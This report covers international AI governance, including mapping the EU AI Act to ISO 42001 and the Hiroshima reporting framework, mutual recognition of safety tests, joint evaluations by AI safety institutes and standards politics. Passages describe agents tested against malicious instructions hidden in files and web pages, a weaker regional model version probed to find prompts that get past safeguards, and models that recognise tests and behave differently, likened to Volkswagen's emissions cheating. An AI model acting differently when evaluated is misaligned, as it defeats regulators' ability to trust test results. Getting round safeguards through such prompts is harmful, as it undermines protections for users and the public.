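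ISO/IEC 42001 only partly matches the European standard EN 18286. Both cover governance, documentation and responsibilities across an AI system's life, so a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 should already have much of the necessary organisation in place. But ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set its own objectives for AI, while EN 18286 supports the AI Act, which protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights from particular products. Following EN 18286 also gives a company a presumption of compliance with the Act, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not.

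People have published unofficial tables to fill this gap. A personal project called *EU AI Act / NIST AI RMF / ISO 42001* maps 30 controls across the three frameworks and lists five EU obligations with no equivalent in the other two. The anonymous *EU AI Act ↔ ISO 42001 mapping* pairs the ISO standard's clauses on leadership and AI policy with Articles 16 and 17 of the Act, and advises companies to write each document once, to the stricter rule. That advice works for deadlines, but not where one authority requires a public report and another requires a confidential one, because neither rule is stricter.

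Both tables treat August 2026 as the start of the EU's high-risk duties, which the EU has since postponed. More careful work also goes out of date quickly. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the code's third draft with what leading AI companies already did or had promised to do, but the final code came out the same month as the report. A crosswalk needs to state which version of each text it covers, and someone has to keep it up to date.

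### The Hiroshima reports and the EU's rules

In 2023, under its Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 agreed a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. It later asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring whether companies followed the code. The OECD launched a voluntary reporting framework in February 2025, and the first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

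Organisations answer questions on seven themes, including risk evaluation, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes the answers. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) reviewed the first round of answers for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. They found that the framework's flexibility let many kinds of organisation take part but made their reports harder to compare, and that it was unclear who the reports were for.

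The OECD released a second version of its reporting framework on 28 May 2026. Model developers, application developers and organisations that use AI can now concentrate on the questions relevant to them. Several questions now combine tick boxes with written answers, which makes the reports easier to compare. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations promised to report, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026) counts 31 reports between June and September.

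In June 2026 the French AI safety centre CeSIA compared the new questions with the AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter present the results in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026). The EU's rules cover the subject of 80 per cent of the questions, and "58% of these" align strongly or partly with the EU's requirements. The second percentage is therefore a share of the first, and the share of all questions that align is

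0.80 × 0.58 = 0.464, or about 46 per cent.

Out of every 100 questions, about 46 would align at least partly with the EU's rules, 34 would concern a subject the rules cover but not align even partly, and 20 would concern subjects the rules don't cover. Some of those 20 may come from themes such as research and investment, which have no obvious counterpart among a company's duties under the Act.

Ségerie and Salter call the overlap substantial and present it as good news for companies that already comply with EU law, since they can reuse their evidence in a Hiroshima report. That is reasonable, but the figures cover reuse only in that direction. Suppose the Hiroshima framework had 50 questions and the EU had 200 requirements. If 23 questions each matched a different requirement, the matches would cover 46 per cent of the questions but under 12 per cent of the requirements. A company that had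 completed only a Hiroshima report could still have to do nearly all the work of complying with EU law.

The OECD publishes the answers organisations give in their Hiroshima reports, so it tells them to leave out confidential data. A company therefore cannot simply copy across the detailed test results that it gives to the EU's AI Office. The OECD checks that a company has answered every question and that its links work, but does not assess whether the answers are right. A regulator could use a report to learn which tests a company claims to run, but would need other evidence that the company ran them well.

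### How much work a map can save

Suppose five regimes each cost a company 100 to satisfy, in thousands of dollars, say. Done separately, the work costs 500. If 60 per cent of the first regime's work is reusable in each of the others, the company pays 100 for the first and 40 for each of the other four:

100 + 4 × 40 = 260.

More generally, with *n* regimes that each cost *c*, and a reusable share *r*, the total is

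*c* × [1 + (*n* − 1)(1 − *r*)].

The company saves 240, or 48 per cent. The saving is less than 60 per cent because the company still has to do all of the first regime's work. With only two regimes, the total falls from 200 to 140, a saving of 30 per cent, so a company that sells in many regions gains most from a crosswalk.

Crosswalks between regions usually count matching requirements, but the saving depends on how much of the compliance cost those requirements account for. Writing down who is responsible for AI safety might take an afternoon, while testing a model for help with biological weapons might take a team several weeks. Suppose compliance costs 100 units in each of five regions, and matching work from the first can be reused in the other four. If 60 per cent of the requirements match but account for only 30 per cent of the cost, the total is 380 units, instead of the 260 implied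 by counting requirements. Policies and organisational charts are easier to match than tests, so counting requirements probably overstates the saving.

Making a crosswalk also costs money. If 1,000 companies each make their own, they pay 1,000 times for much the same table. A regulator or standards body could publish one for everybody.

### A risk label that software can read

Even with a published crosswalk, each company would still have to fill in several sets of forms. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes replacing them with one digital file, called an AI risk manifest, which it compares to a nutrition label. Every field has a fixed name and format so that a regulator's software can find the relevant information. A built-in crosswalk links the fields to the AI Act's duties and the four parts of NIST's framework.

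Their example is an invented system that helps recruiters sort CVs.

| Part of the manifest | Example |
|---|---|
| Where the system is available | EU, United States and Bangladesh |
| Forbidden use | Hiring decisions without human review |
| Test data | 50,000 cases from the EU |
| Gender gap among suitable candidates | 0.04, against a limit of 0.05 |
| Lowest ratio between age groups' selection rates | 0.82, against a limit of 0.80 |
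| Known weakness | Too few candidates with non-traditional education |
| Audits | Digital fingerprints of an internal audit and an outside report |

Two regulators could apply different limits to the same age figure. A ratio of 0.82 means that if the system selects 50 per cent of candidates in the most successful age group, it selects 41 per cent in the least successful one. The system would pass in a country with a minimum of 0.80 and fail in one with a minimum of 0.85, and neither country would need a new test. A regulator in Bangladesh could also see from the manifest that all the test data came from the EU, and therefore that the tests did not show how the system treats Bangladeshi applicants.

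Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that the digital signatures in their proposal can prove that nobody has altered a result since the company signed it, but not that the result was honest. A developer could choose easy test cases and sign a flattering score. Wasi and colleagues want independent auditors to repeat tests on the same data, using the data's digital fingerprint to confirm that the company has not swapped it.

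The paper's proposal also leaves each country's legal limits unchanged, and the paper acknowledges that methods for measuring AI risks are still immature. If developers can do well on a measure without making the system safer, a standard file could spread what the paper calls "compliance theater". Frequent format changes would burden companies, so the paper suggests a major new version only every few years, with faster updates to separate modules.

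Another weakness is the proposal's choice of measures, which concentrate on bias, energy use and the origin of data. The proposal has fields for known vulnerabilities and possible attacks, but no standard measure of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, which is among the main concerns of the EU's code and California's law.

Wasi and colleagues expect public buyers to start requiring manifests within one or two years, cloud companies to settle on a format within about three, and ISO and IEC perhaps to adopt it after four or five. Their precedent is the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, which spread after the US government began to demand it from suppliers. An advantage of spreading a standard this way is that it needs no treaty. But a shared format for AI risks may be harder to agree on than the precedent suggests, because experts disagree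 about how to measure fairness, while a program either contains a component or does not.

### What a match leaves open

Two frameworks can use the same word for different things. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, warn that one team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially from another's. One claim might be that a model copes with spelling mistakes, and the other that it resists deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. Someone who compared only the headings would wrongly record a full match.

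Lee and colleagues study safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case separates the claim, the evidence and the argument that connects them. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot give useful help to someone making a biological weapon. Its evidence is that testers failed to get such help, and its argument is that the testers were at least as skilled and persistent as a real attacker. A second regulator might trust the test results but reject the argument because the testers stopped after two days. A crosswalk with a row for "assesses biological risk" would not show this disagreement, but one that matched claims, evidence and arguments separately could.

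The grade "partial" causes a similar problem, because it can mean either that a report lacks a signature or that nobody has tested the model in the local language. A company can add the signature in an hour, while the testing may take weeks and reveal a danger. A useful table would give the reason for each partial match and estimate the remaining work.

Reused evidence can also be out of date. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which can change without notice. If the model behind the recruitment software changes in March, test results from February may no longer describe the software, even if the two countries' requirements match exactly.

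Even when two regions' requirements match fully, neither regulator has to accept the other's results. The OECD states that a Hiroshima report "does not constitute compliance or equivalence with other frameworks". In *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) pointed to the lack of an official crosswalk between jurisdictions' rules, and to certification schemes that had no mutual recognition agreements. In its *Policy Brief*, CEIMIA, the Montreal research centre behind their work, asks standards bodies to produce crosswalks faster and governments to invest in mutual recognition. A crosswalk is not enough for mutual recognition, because a regulator usually needs legal authority to accept another country's results in place of its own.

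## Accepting safety tests done abroad

Two regulators can require the same test and still make a company take it twice. Makers of phones and network equipment had this problem because a country could insist on testing in its own laboratory even after a foreign one had made the measurement. Mutual recognition, in which countries accept each other's tests, removes the second test. Governments have used it for telecommunications equipment since the late 1990s, with mixed results. Government institutes have begun to test AI models together, but their joint exercises do not oblige any regulator to accept another country's findings.

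### From an accredited laboratory to an accepted certificate

Suppose a Korean company wants to sell a phone in the United States. The two governments can build up recognition of tests done abroad in five steps, each of which requires the American regulator to trust Korean institutions with more responsibility.

1. An accreditation body inspects a Korean laboratory, usually against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. It checks the staff, equipment, methods and margins of error.
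2. The Korean government nominates the laboratory, and the American regulator agrees to accept its work.
3. The laboratory tests the phone against the American rules. An American certification body reads the report and decides whether to approve the phone.
4. A Korean certification body makes that decision itself, still under the American rules.
5. The American regulator admits a phone that meets only the Korean rules.

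Steps 3 and 4 are mutual recognition in the weaker sense, because American rules still apply. Only step 5 requires the United States to treat Korea's rules as good enough.

Accreditation bodies also check one another through the international networks ILAC and IAF and their regional groups. ITU distinguishes these networks from agreements between governments. They help a regulator judge an unfamiliar laboratory but do not oblige it to accept the laboratory's reports. A regulator can also rely more on the certifier than on the laboratory. According to NIST's criteria for the Asia-Pacific arrangement, Canada let any laboratory, accredited or not, test radio equipment as long as a recognised certification body then assessed the report.

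### The Asia-Pacific arrangement

APEC, a forum of economies around the Pacific, turned these steps into two phases. In Phase I, members accept test reports from each other's laboratories (ITU, 2012). In Phase II, they also accept each other's certificates. The arrangement covers radio and telephone equipment, and can also cover electrical safety and interference with other electronics.

Telecommunications ministers endorsed the APEC Telecommunications MRA in June 1998, and 16 of the 18 member economies agreed to take part, according to USINFO's *FCC Public Notice Release on APEC Telecommunications MRA* (1998). It took effect on 1 July 1999. In 2010 the ministers endorsed a further arrangement for recognising equivalent technical requirements, which corresponds to step 5.

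APEC's *Mutual Recognition Arrangement for Conformity Assessment of Telecommunications Equipment* (1998) cites a WTO rule that members should accept foreign assessment results "whenever possible", which leaves regulators a lot of room to refuse. The arrangement is voluntary, but economies that join must set up procedures to carry it out (APEC, 2001).

It is hard to tell how much companies used the arrangement. RCR Wireless' *Asia-Pacific Briefs* reported that it covered about 45 billion US dollars of trans-Pacific trade, but that is the size of the market, not the value of goods that benefited. APEC's *Fostering International Trade* (2010) credits it with lower costs and faster approvals, though APEC was reviewing its own work. APEC now lists all 21 of its economies as partners, but the list overstates how far recognition goes because each pair of economies puts the phases into effect separately.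 The United States, for example, has never applied the arrangement with China.

### The agreement between the EU and the United States

The EU and the United States signed a broader agreement in May 1998, covering telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic interference, electrical safety, recreational boats, medicines and medical devices. In telecommunications, it let approved bodies on each side certify equipment under the other's rules. This part worked, but it soon became less useful to American exporters because in 2000 Europe began to let manufacturers declare for themselves that most radio equipment complied.

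The electrical safety part of the treaty stalled because the American workplace safety agency still insisted on approving laboratories through its own programme after the treaty took effect. Recognition of medicine factory inspections also failed at first. It began to work only after the two sides revised the text in 2017 and American officials assessed the inspectorate of each EU country, which they finished in 2019. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if trade officials signed it before the safety regulators trusted each other's assessors.

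### The Global Certification Forum

In 1999, as European governments were giving up compulsory approval, phone operators and manufacturers also set up a scheme that needed no treaty, the Global Certification Forum. To certify a phone, a laboratory connects it to a simulated network and runs tests based on 3GPP's specifications. Engineers then try the phone on several operators' live networks. Operators in many countries accept the certification, so a manufacturer does not have to repeat all the tests for each of them.

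Operators cared about the results because a faulty phone leads to complaints and can disturb the network. But the forum's certification did not replace legal approval, and North American operators kept their own similar scheme, PTCRB. Banks or hospitals that buy AI software could likewise agree to accept a common test report without waiting for governments. They would have less reason, though, to pay for tests of dangers to outsiders, such as whether a model helps people make weapons.

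### One model tested by three institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Until late 2025 it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found three published joint exercises, none after July 2025.

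In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They used easy, well-known tests because they wanted to compare methods. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, their scores initially differed by more than 5 percentage points, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). The institutes then shared their code and records and found two causes. Their programs picked out the model's final answer in different ways, and they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score for the same model rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the American 96.4 and British 94.8.

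On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the same model scored 73.3 when Britain tested it, 77.5 when Singapore did and 82.7 when the United States did. The American score was higher because the American institute had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving the instructions, not because of a mistake. With a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed in the United States and failed in the other two countries.

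Asking more questions would not solve this problem. If a model answers a share *p* of questions correctly, a laboratory asks *n* questions, and differences between laboratories add a standard deviation of *s*, the total standard deviation is

√(*s*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If *p* is 90 per cent and *s* is 3 percentage points, the total is 3.15 points with 1,000 questions and 3.01 with 10,000. Agreeing on the method would reduce the total much more than adding questions would.

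The second exercise, in February 2025, combined the multilingual tests with cybersecurity tests. Britain ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and on 13,000 prompts from France, with ten attempts at each. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that agreeing on prompts and software beforehand saved time. But only Britain ran these tests, so the exercise could not show whether another laboratory would get the same results.

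### Testing agents that use tools

The third exercise, in July 2025, concerned AI agents. Every member except the United States took part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands of the exercise.

In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two openly available models on Cybench and on 79 tasks from Intercode, an easier set. They varied one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, led to almost no additional successes. More randomness in the output reduced one model's success rate but had little effect on the other's.

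Faults in the test environment could also make a model look less capable. A search of the records found signs of such faults in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts. A regulator that saw only the score might conclude that the model was too weak to be dangerous.

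Results also varied from one attempt to the next. One model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of completing a task each time. A laboratory that counts single attempts will report about 30 per cent, while one that counts any success in ten attempts will report

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97 per cent.

Both figures are correct, but the second is a better guide to what a patient attacker could do.

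The other strand tested whether two models would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. On average, one model passed 46 per cent of the tasks and the other 23 per cent. These rates reflect ability as well as safety, since an agent could fail a harmless task because it couldn't operate the tools. In Farsi, the models were often better at resisting malicious instructions hidden in a file or web page, but the Canadian institute suspected that this was because they followed Farsi instructions less well, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

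Two other models graded the agents' behaviour. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Sometimes an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. Human graders marked this as a failure, but a grading model might pass it because the agent had not finished.

Singapore and Korea later ran an exercise closer to what mutual recognition would need. Each institute tested the same scenarios in its own environment, using an agreed method. The exercise, reported in Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), examined whether agents could finish ordinary work without exposing private data. The 12 tasks included preparing for a new employee's arrival. None of the three agents completed every scenario both correctly and safely.

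The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to score all answers the same way, but to adapt prompts to each model when measuring the most it can do. That is sensible, but it means identical instructions do not guarantee a fair comparison. The guidance leaves out tests of agents and deliberate attempts to defeat safeguards, two areas where regulators most need comparable results. Members plan to address agents in later guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

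### Singapore's testers and Europe's assessors

Singapore is building a market for independent AI testing. In a pilot between February and May 2025, its AI Verify Foundation and IMDA paired 17 organisations that used AI with 16 specialist testers. In July 2025 they launched a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. By mid-2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 "geographies", according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026).

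The sandbox tests finished applications rather than the general models they are built on. This makes it easier to choose realistic test questions, but a result for a bank's chatbot is weak evidence about a hospital's chatbot built on the same model. Testing also remains labour-intensive. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that the pilot needed human experts at every stage.

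In May 2026 Singapore announced an accreditation programme for testing firms, due to start by the third quarter. It would assess their technical skill, finances and readiness to operate, according to The Edge Singapore. Singapore has also proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmark tests and red-teaming of generative AI. Enterprise Singapore, the government agency behind the proposal, expects the standard to make results easier to reproduce and compare. A foreign regulator would need both to accept tests done in Singapore, because a competent firm that uses its own method can still produce results nobody else can use.

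Article 39 of the EU AI Act already allows an assessment body in another country to do the work of a European one if that country has an agreement with the EU. The body must meet the Act's requirements for assessors or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. This arrangement corresponds to step 4, because the foreign body could issue a certificate under European rules.

Article 39 has limited use for now. The EU wrote its existing recognition agreements for other products, such as machinery and medicines. Companies can also assess most of the Act's listed high-risk uses themselves, including hiring software, without an outside body at home or abroad. The article would matter more for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. It does not cover the duties on makers of general-purpose models, which the AI Office supervises directly.

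### What recognition requires

| Condition | Telecommunications equipment | AI models and applications |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable measurements | Shared methods and calibrated instruments | Scores depend on prompts, tools, settings and graders |
| A fixed version | A model number, with new tests after important changes | A developer can change a hosted model or its filters at any time |
| Competent, independent laboratories | Decades of accreditation | Accreditation is only beginning |
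| Access to the product | A sample from the manufacturer | The developer controls access to closed models |
| Similar levels of protection | Necessary only if one country accepts another's rules | The same, but regions disagree more about which harms count |

Telecommunications laboratories can check one another by measuring the same device. AI testing laboratories could do the same with a downloadable model whose files never change. A laboratory whose scores fell outside an agreed margin would have to find out why before regulators accepted its reports on other models. The network's first exercise was similar, although it had no pass mark for the laboratories.

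It is harder to ensure that the AI model in use is the version that was tested. A test report would have to identify the model version and its hidden instructions, filters and tools. If every small change cancelled the report, companies that update their models weekly would never have a valid one. An agreement could instead require a short repeat test after each update, and a full test if the score moved by more than a set amount. The short test could still miss a rare but severe failure, so changes to safeguards against weapons or cyberattacks should probably require a full test whatever the score.

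A laboratory's independence depends on who owns and pays it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, make payment depend on the findings, or have other significant business with them. A consultancy that tests a developer's model and also advises the developer's managers could fail the last condition.

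Access to the product is a bigger obstacle for AI testing than it was for phones. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. The companies may provide versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). These versions help testers find out what a model could do if someone defeated its safeguards. A laboratory in another country may not have such a version, and without one it cannot repeat the test. Accepting the US result would save a foreign regulator the most work in these cases, but it would also be least able to check the result. The regulator could ask to send an observer or have its own institute repeat part of the test.

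Regions need similar levels of protection only at step 5, for example when Europe accepts a product that meets only Korean rules. Such acceptance could be possible for some extreme risks, but it is hard to imagine for political content.

### When a model recognises the test

Even a perfectly repeatable test can give misleading results if a model behaves differently outside it. In the third joint exercise, one task told an agent to invent an identity and apply for a US social security number. The agent complied, but called the task a simulation and warned against misuse in real life. Seah and colleagues found at least two English cases of this simulation awareness in one model and five in the other. Unrealistic tools explained many of these cases, but not all.

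Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests, turned on emissions controls during them, and reduced those controls on the road. A second laboratory running the same test would have got the same misleading result. An AI model could also behave differently during a test, even without being deliberately programmed to, because it may recognize the test from the way it is written.

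Mutual recognition could increase the risk from models that behave differently when they recognise a test, because it could reduce the number of different tests. If five regions relied on one report, a misleading result would affect all five. Regions could reduce the danger by keeping some questions secret, making tests resemble ordinary use, and comparing the results with incidents after release. They could also accept each other's main reports while still running a few tests of their own.

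### Test reports first, and the lenient laboratory

There is a good case for recognising foreign AI test reports before foreign certificates. A report describes what a model did, while a certificate also includes a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. Regulators disagree about that judgement, and the EU's code leaves much of it to companies. Regulators could accept the same test results and still make different decisions about the product.

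Starting with reports also gives regulators time to learn which laboratories are reliable. If a laboratory makes a serious mistake, the regulator can reject its report before a product goes on sale. However, companies still have to wait for several separate decisions.

The main objection is that companies would choose the most lenient laboratory. Laboratories usually depend on fees from the companies whose products they test, so a strict one may lose customers. In 2012 journalists from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph offered European assessment bodies a fictitious hip implant with a dangerous design, and found one willing to approve it. Those bodies all worked under the same European law, so common rules are not enough to stop companies from seeking out lenient testers.

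Chance can help a company even if every laboratory is honest. A model just short of China's 90 per cent threshold, for example, can still pass about one time in six. If the company goes to five laboratories, the chance that at least one passes it is

1 − (5/6)⁵ ≈ 60 per cent.

A company with five safety test reports could submit the favourable one and discard the other four. Regulators could prevent this by requiring companies to register each test before it starts and disclose every result.

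Regulators could deal with lenient laboratories by demanding full test records, repeating a sample of tests and no longer accepting tests from laboratories that consistently report better results than others. Some of these checks would be cheaper for AI than for phones, since a regulator can test a public chatbot from its own office. The checks still take money and expertise, which many countries lack.

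### Countries with little testing capacity

In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a brief for Partnership on AI, Dias reports that access to closed models can cost evaluators thousands of dollars. About 75 per cent of the world's AI chip clusters are in the United States, and only 33 countries host data centres capable of training or running AI. Local tests also take time. To adapt an American bias test for India, researchers had to revise its questions, have people check them, translate them into seven languages and develop new measures.

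For these countries, accepting foreign reports could be the only affordable way to learn about some dangers. But recognition would not really be mutual if all the accepted laboratories were in rich countries. In the third joint exercise, for example, Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks and graded answers in Kiswahili, while Singapore ran the tests. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises. They found none for Canada either, so national income is not the whole explanation.

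Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects. Where Africans designed a project but did not control the computing power and other resources it depended on, they had at most partial independence. The researchers recommend that each participant in a joint exercise have direct access to the models and lead at least one part.

Some useful local tests are fairly cheap. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours of advanced chip time for one study of speech recognition, and a South African team tested language models mainly on its university's own hardware. A country with a small budget could accept foreign test reports on biological weapons or cyberattacks and spend its own money on tests for local languages and scams. It could accept the foreign reports only if it received the full records and could add its own questions. Several countries could also share a laboratory, which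 would give them more staff and more influence when they asked a developer for access.

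## Distrust between states and control of the standards bodies

A regulator can inspect a foreign laboratory, but it cannot as easily resolve a suspicion that the other country wrote its standard to help its own companies or spies. Such suspicions shaped three telecommunications standards: WAPI, a Chinese security standard for wireless internet; TD-SCDMA, China's third-generation mobile system; and A5/2, a deliberately weak cipher for GSM networks in some export markets.

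### WAPI and the secret algorithm

Early Wi-Fi was easy to break into because its first encryption scheme used a short key that everyone on a network shared. In August 2001, China's Ministry of Information Industry set up a group of research institutes and manufacturers, including Huawei and Lenovo, to design a replacement. In *WAPI*, Gao (2008) traces what became of this effort.

On 26 November 2003 two Chinese agencies announced that, from 1 December, nobody could make, import or sell wireless network equipment in China unless it followed WAPI. The government treated the encryption algorithm as a state secret and gave it to only eleven Chinese companies. Foreign manufacturers had to make a production agreement with one of these companies, many of which were their competitors.

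American companies feared paying high fees and losing their chip designs. China postponed the deadline for adopting WAPI, its wireless security standard, to 1 June 2004, but the Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group, threatened that its members would stop shipping equipment to China. Intel said it had no plans to sell WAPI chips. In March 2004 the US Secretary of State, the Commerce Secretary and the Trade Representative wrote to two Chinese vice premiers, much as their predecessors had written to the European Commission about the UMTS mobile standard.

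The governments settled on 21 April. China suspended the requirement indefinitely, and the United States promised to ease some controls on technology exports and to support China's bid for "market economy status" in the WTO. China also had a practical reason to suspend the requirement. Only one company, Founder, had certified WAPI products, so Chinese shops would have had almost no wireless equipment to sell if the ban had taken effect in June. Two ministry officials said that Founder's access points were expensive to make and did not work with existing Wi-Fi.

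China then asked ISO and IEC to make WAPI an international standard. Its rival was 802.11i, an improved security standard from IEEE, a US-based engineering association. Three of the five Chinese experts could not attend a meeting in Florida in November 2004 because the United States refused them visas. At the next meeting, in Frankfurt, the organisers took WAPI off the agenda and the Chinese delegation walked out. When voting closed in March 2006, 8 of the 30 voting countries had supported WAPI, and 24 of 31 had supported 802.11i.

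China called the process unfair, and the refused visas partly support that complaint. But ISO members also had a good technical reason to vote no. WAPI's developers had worked largely in private and had not disclosed all of the technology, so outsiders could not rule out a back door, a hidden way to read encrypted messages. China published the cipher only in January 2006, after voting had begun.

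Gao considers WAPI more advanced than its rivals because it used elliptic-curve cryptography while they used symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share a key. That comparison is doubtful, since WAPI also encrypted data with a symmetric cipher, and elliptic-curve methods serve other purposes, such as checking identities.

WAPI survived in a smaller role. At the end of 2005 China told government buyers to give priority to domestic wireless technology, and from 2009 it approved phones with ordinary Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI. WAPI's cipher, now called SM4, became part of an international standard in 2021, after cryptographers outside China had had 15 years to examine it.

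### TD-SCDMA inside the shared specifications

FierceWireless' *China's wireless encryption standard rejected* compares WAPI, the encryption standard, with TD-SCDMA, a third-generation mobile standard, because China hoped both would reduce its reliance on foreign technology and strengthen its own companies. However, China took TD-SCDMA to the international bodies years before it built a network. A Chinese state research academy developed the system with Siemens and submitted it to the ITU in 1998. The ITU included it in its family of third-generation standards in 2000, and 3GPP added it to the common specifications in 2001.

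Because TD-SCDMA sends and receives on the same frequencies, an operator can use a single band of spectrum rather than a pair, and can give downloads more time than uploads. 3GPP specified it as a version of the time-division mode with 1.28 million chips per second, a third of the W-CDMA rate.

The Chinese system took a long time to mature, and this hurt its customers. China did not license any third-generation network until January 2009, more than seven years after Japan's first one opened. It then gave each of its three operators a different standard. China Mobile, the largest, got the Chinese system, TD-SCDMA, while China Unicom got W-CDMA and China Telecom got cdma2000. Few foreign manufacturers wanted to design phones for a system that only one operator used. China Unicom started selling the iPhone in October 2009, but China Mobile's customers had to wait until January 2014.

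China Mobile nevertheless had nearly 200 million third-generation customers by the end of 2013, and Chinese manufacturers had learned to build a whole mobile system. China Mobile also became a powerful supporter of time-division LTE, which 3GPP developed alongside the version for paired spectrum. Operators in Japan, India and the United States adopted it too. It is hard to say how much TD-SCDMA contributed to that success, because operators abroad also owned unpaired spectrum and would have wanted such a version of LTE anyway.

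TD-SCDMA was a compatibility standard, so it is less relevant to AI safety than WAPI is. But it shows that a government can keep its own technology within the common specifications. A Chinese module in a shared AI test would be a similar arrangement. It could do less damage than TD-SCDMA did, because chatbot users would not need a different phone, as TD-SCDMA users did.

### A5/2 and the danger of a weaker tier

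GSM encrypts speech between the phone and the base station. In the late 1980s its designers produced two ciphers, A5/1 for Western Europe and the weaker A5/2 for countries to which Western governments restricted exports of strong encryption.

A5/2 mixes the output of three registers, which are short rows of bits that shift along one place at a time. A fourth register, with 16 unknown bits, controls which of the three move at each step. An eavesdropper can try every possible content of the fourth register,

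2¹⁶ = 65,536,

and for each one solve a set of equations to find the bits in the other three. Trying every key would take far longer. GSM keys of the time typically had 54 secret bits, which gives 2⁵⁴, or about 18 million billion, possibilities.

Ian Goldberg, David Wagner and Lucky Green described an attack on A5/2 in August 1999. In 2003 Elad Barkan, Eli Biham and Nathan Keller found another that needed a few dozen milliseconds of an encrypted call and ran in less than a second on a personal computer.

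The most important finding was that A5/2 also endangered people on networks that did not use it. Phones supported both A5/1 and A5/2 so that their owners could travel, and they used the same key for both. An attacker could record a call protected by A5/1 in London, then use a fake base station to make the phone switch to A5/2 with the same key. Breaking A5/2 revealed the key, which the attacker could use to decrypt the recording. In 2006 the GSMA decided that new phones should stop supporting A5/2, and 3GPP prohibited it in new phones the following year, eight years after the first attack on the cipher.

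An AI developer could create the same problem by offering a version with weaker safeguards in one region. People elsewhere could reach it by hiding their location. They could also study it to find prompts that get around the stronger version's safeguards, since both versions would probably use the same underlying model. Regions therefore have a reason to agree on a common minimum for severe hazards, even if they disagree about everything else.

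### Open methods and secret questions

Cryptographers usually publish a cipher and keep only the key secret, so that outsiders can look for flaws without being able to read anyone's messages. Regulators could similarly publish how AI safety testers choose questions, run the model and grade its answers, but withhold the questions so that developers could not train a model to pass.

This works less well for tests of whether a model helps people make weapons, because the method and the grading rules may contain dangerous knowledge. A government that had to rely on a rival's secret biological weapons test would be in much the same position as an ISO member voting on WAPI. It could ask the rival to run the test on a downloadable model with known weaknesses and see whether the test found them. That would reveal careless testing but probably not deliberate deception.

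### Who writes international AI standards

The United States and China both help to write AI standards in SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. IEC's *Establishment of a new subcommittee on Artificial intelligence* lists the 18 national standards bodies that approved the committee's creation in October 2017. They included those of the United States, China, Russia and India. South Africa's was the only one from Africa, and none came from Latin America.

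ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 participating members and 26 observers, with more than a third of its members from developing countries. The committee first met in Beijing, but its chair, Wael Diab, is American. According to ISO, his term runs until the end of 2027 and the American standards institute, ANSI, provides the secretariat.

In a presentation, Diab described the system as "one country one vote". Under ISO's usual rule for approving a draft, at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. If all 49 participating members voted and nobody else did, 13 votes against would block a standard, so neither the United States nor China could block one alone.

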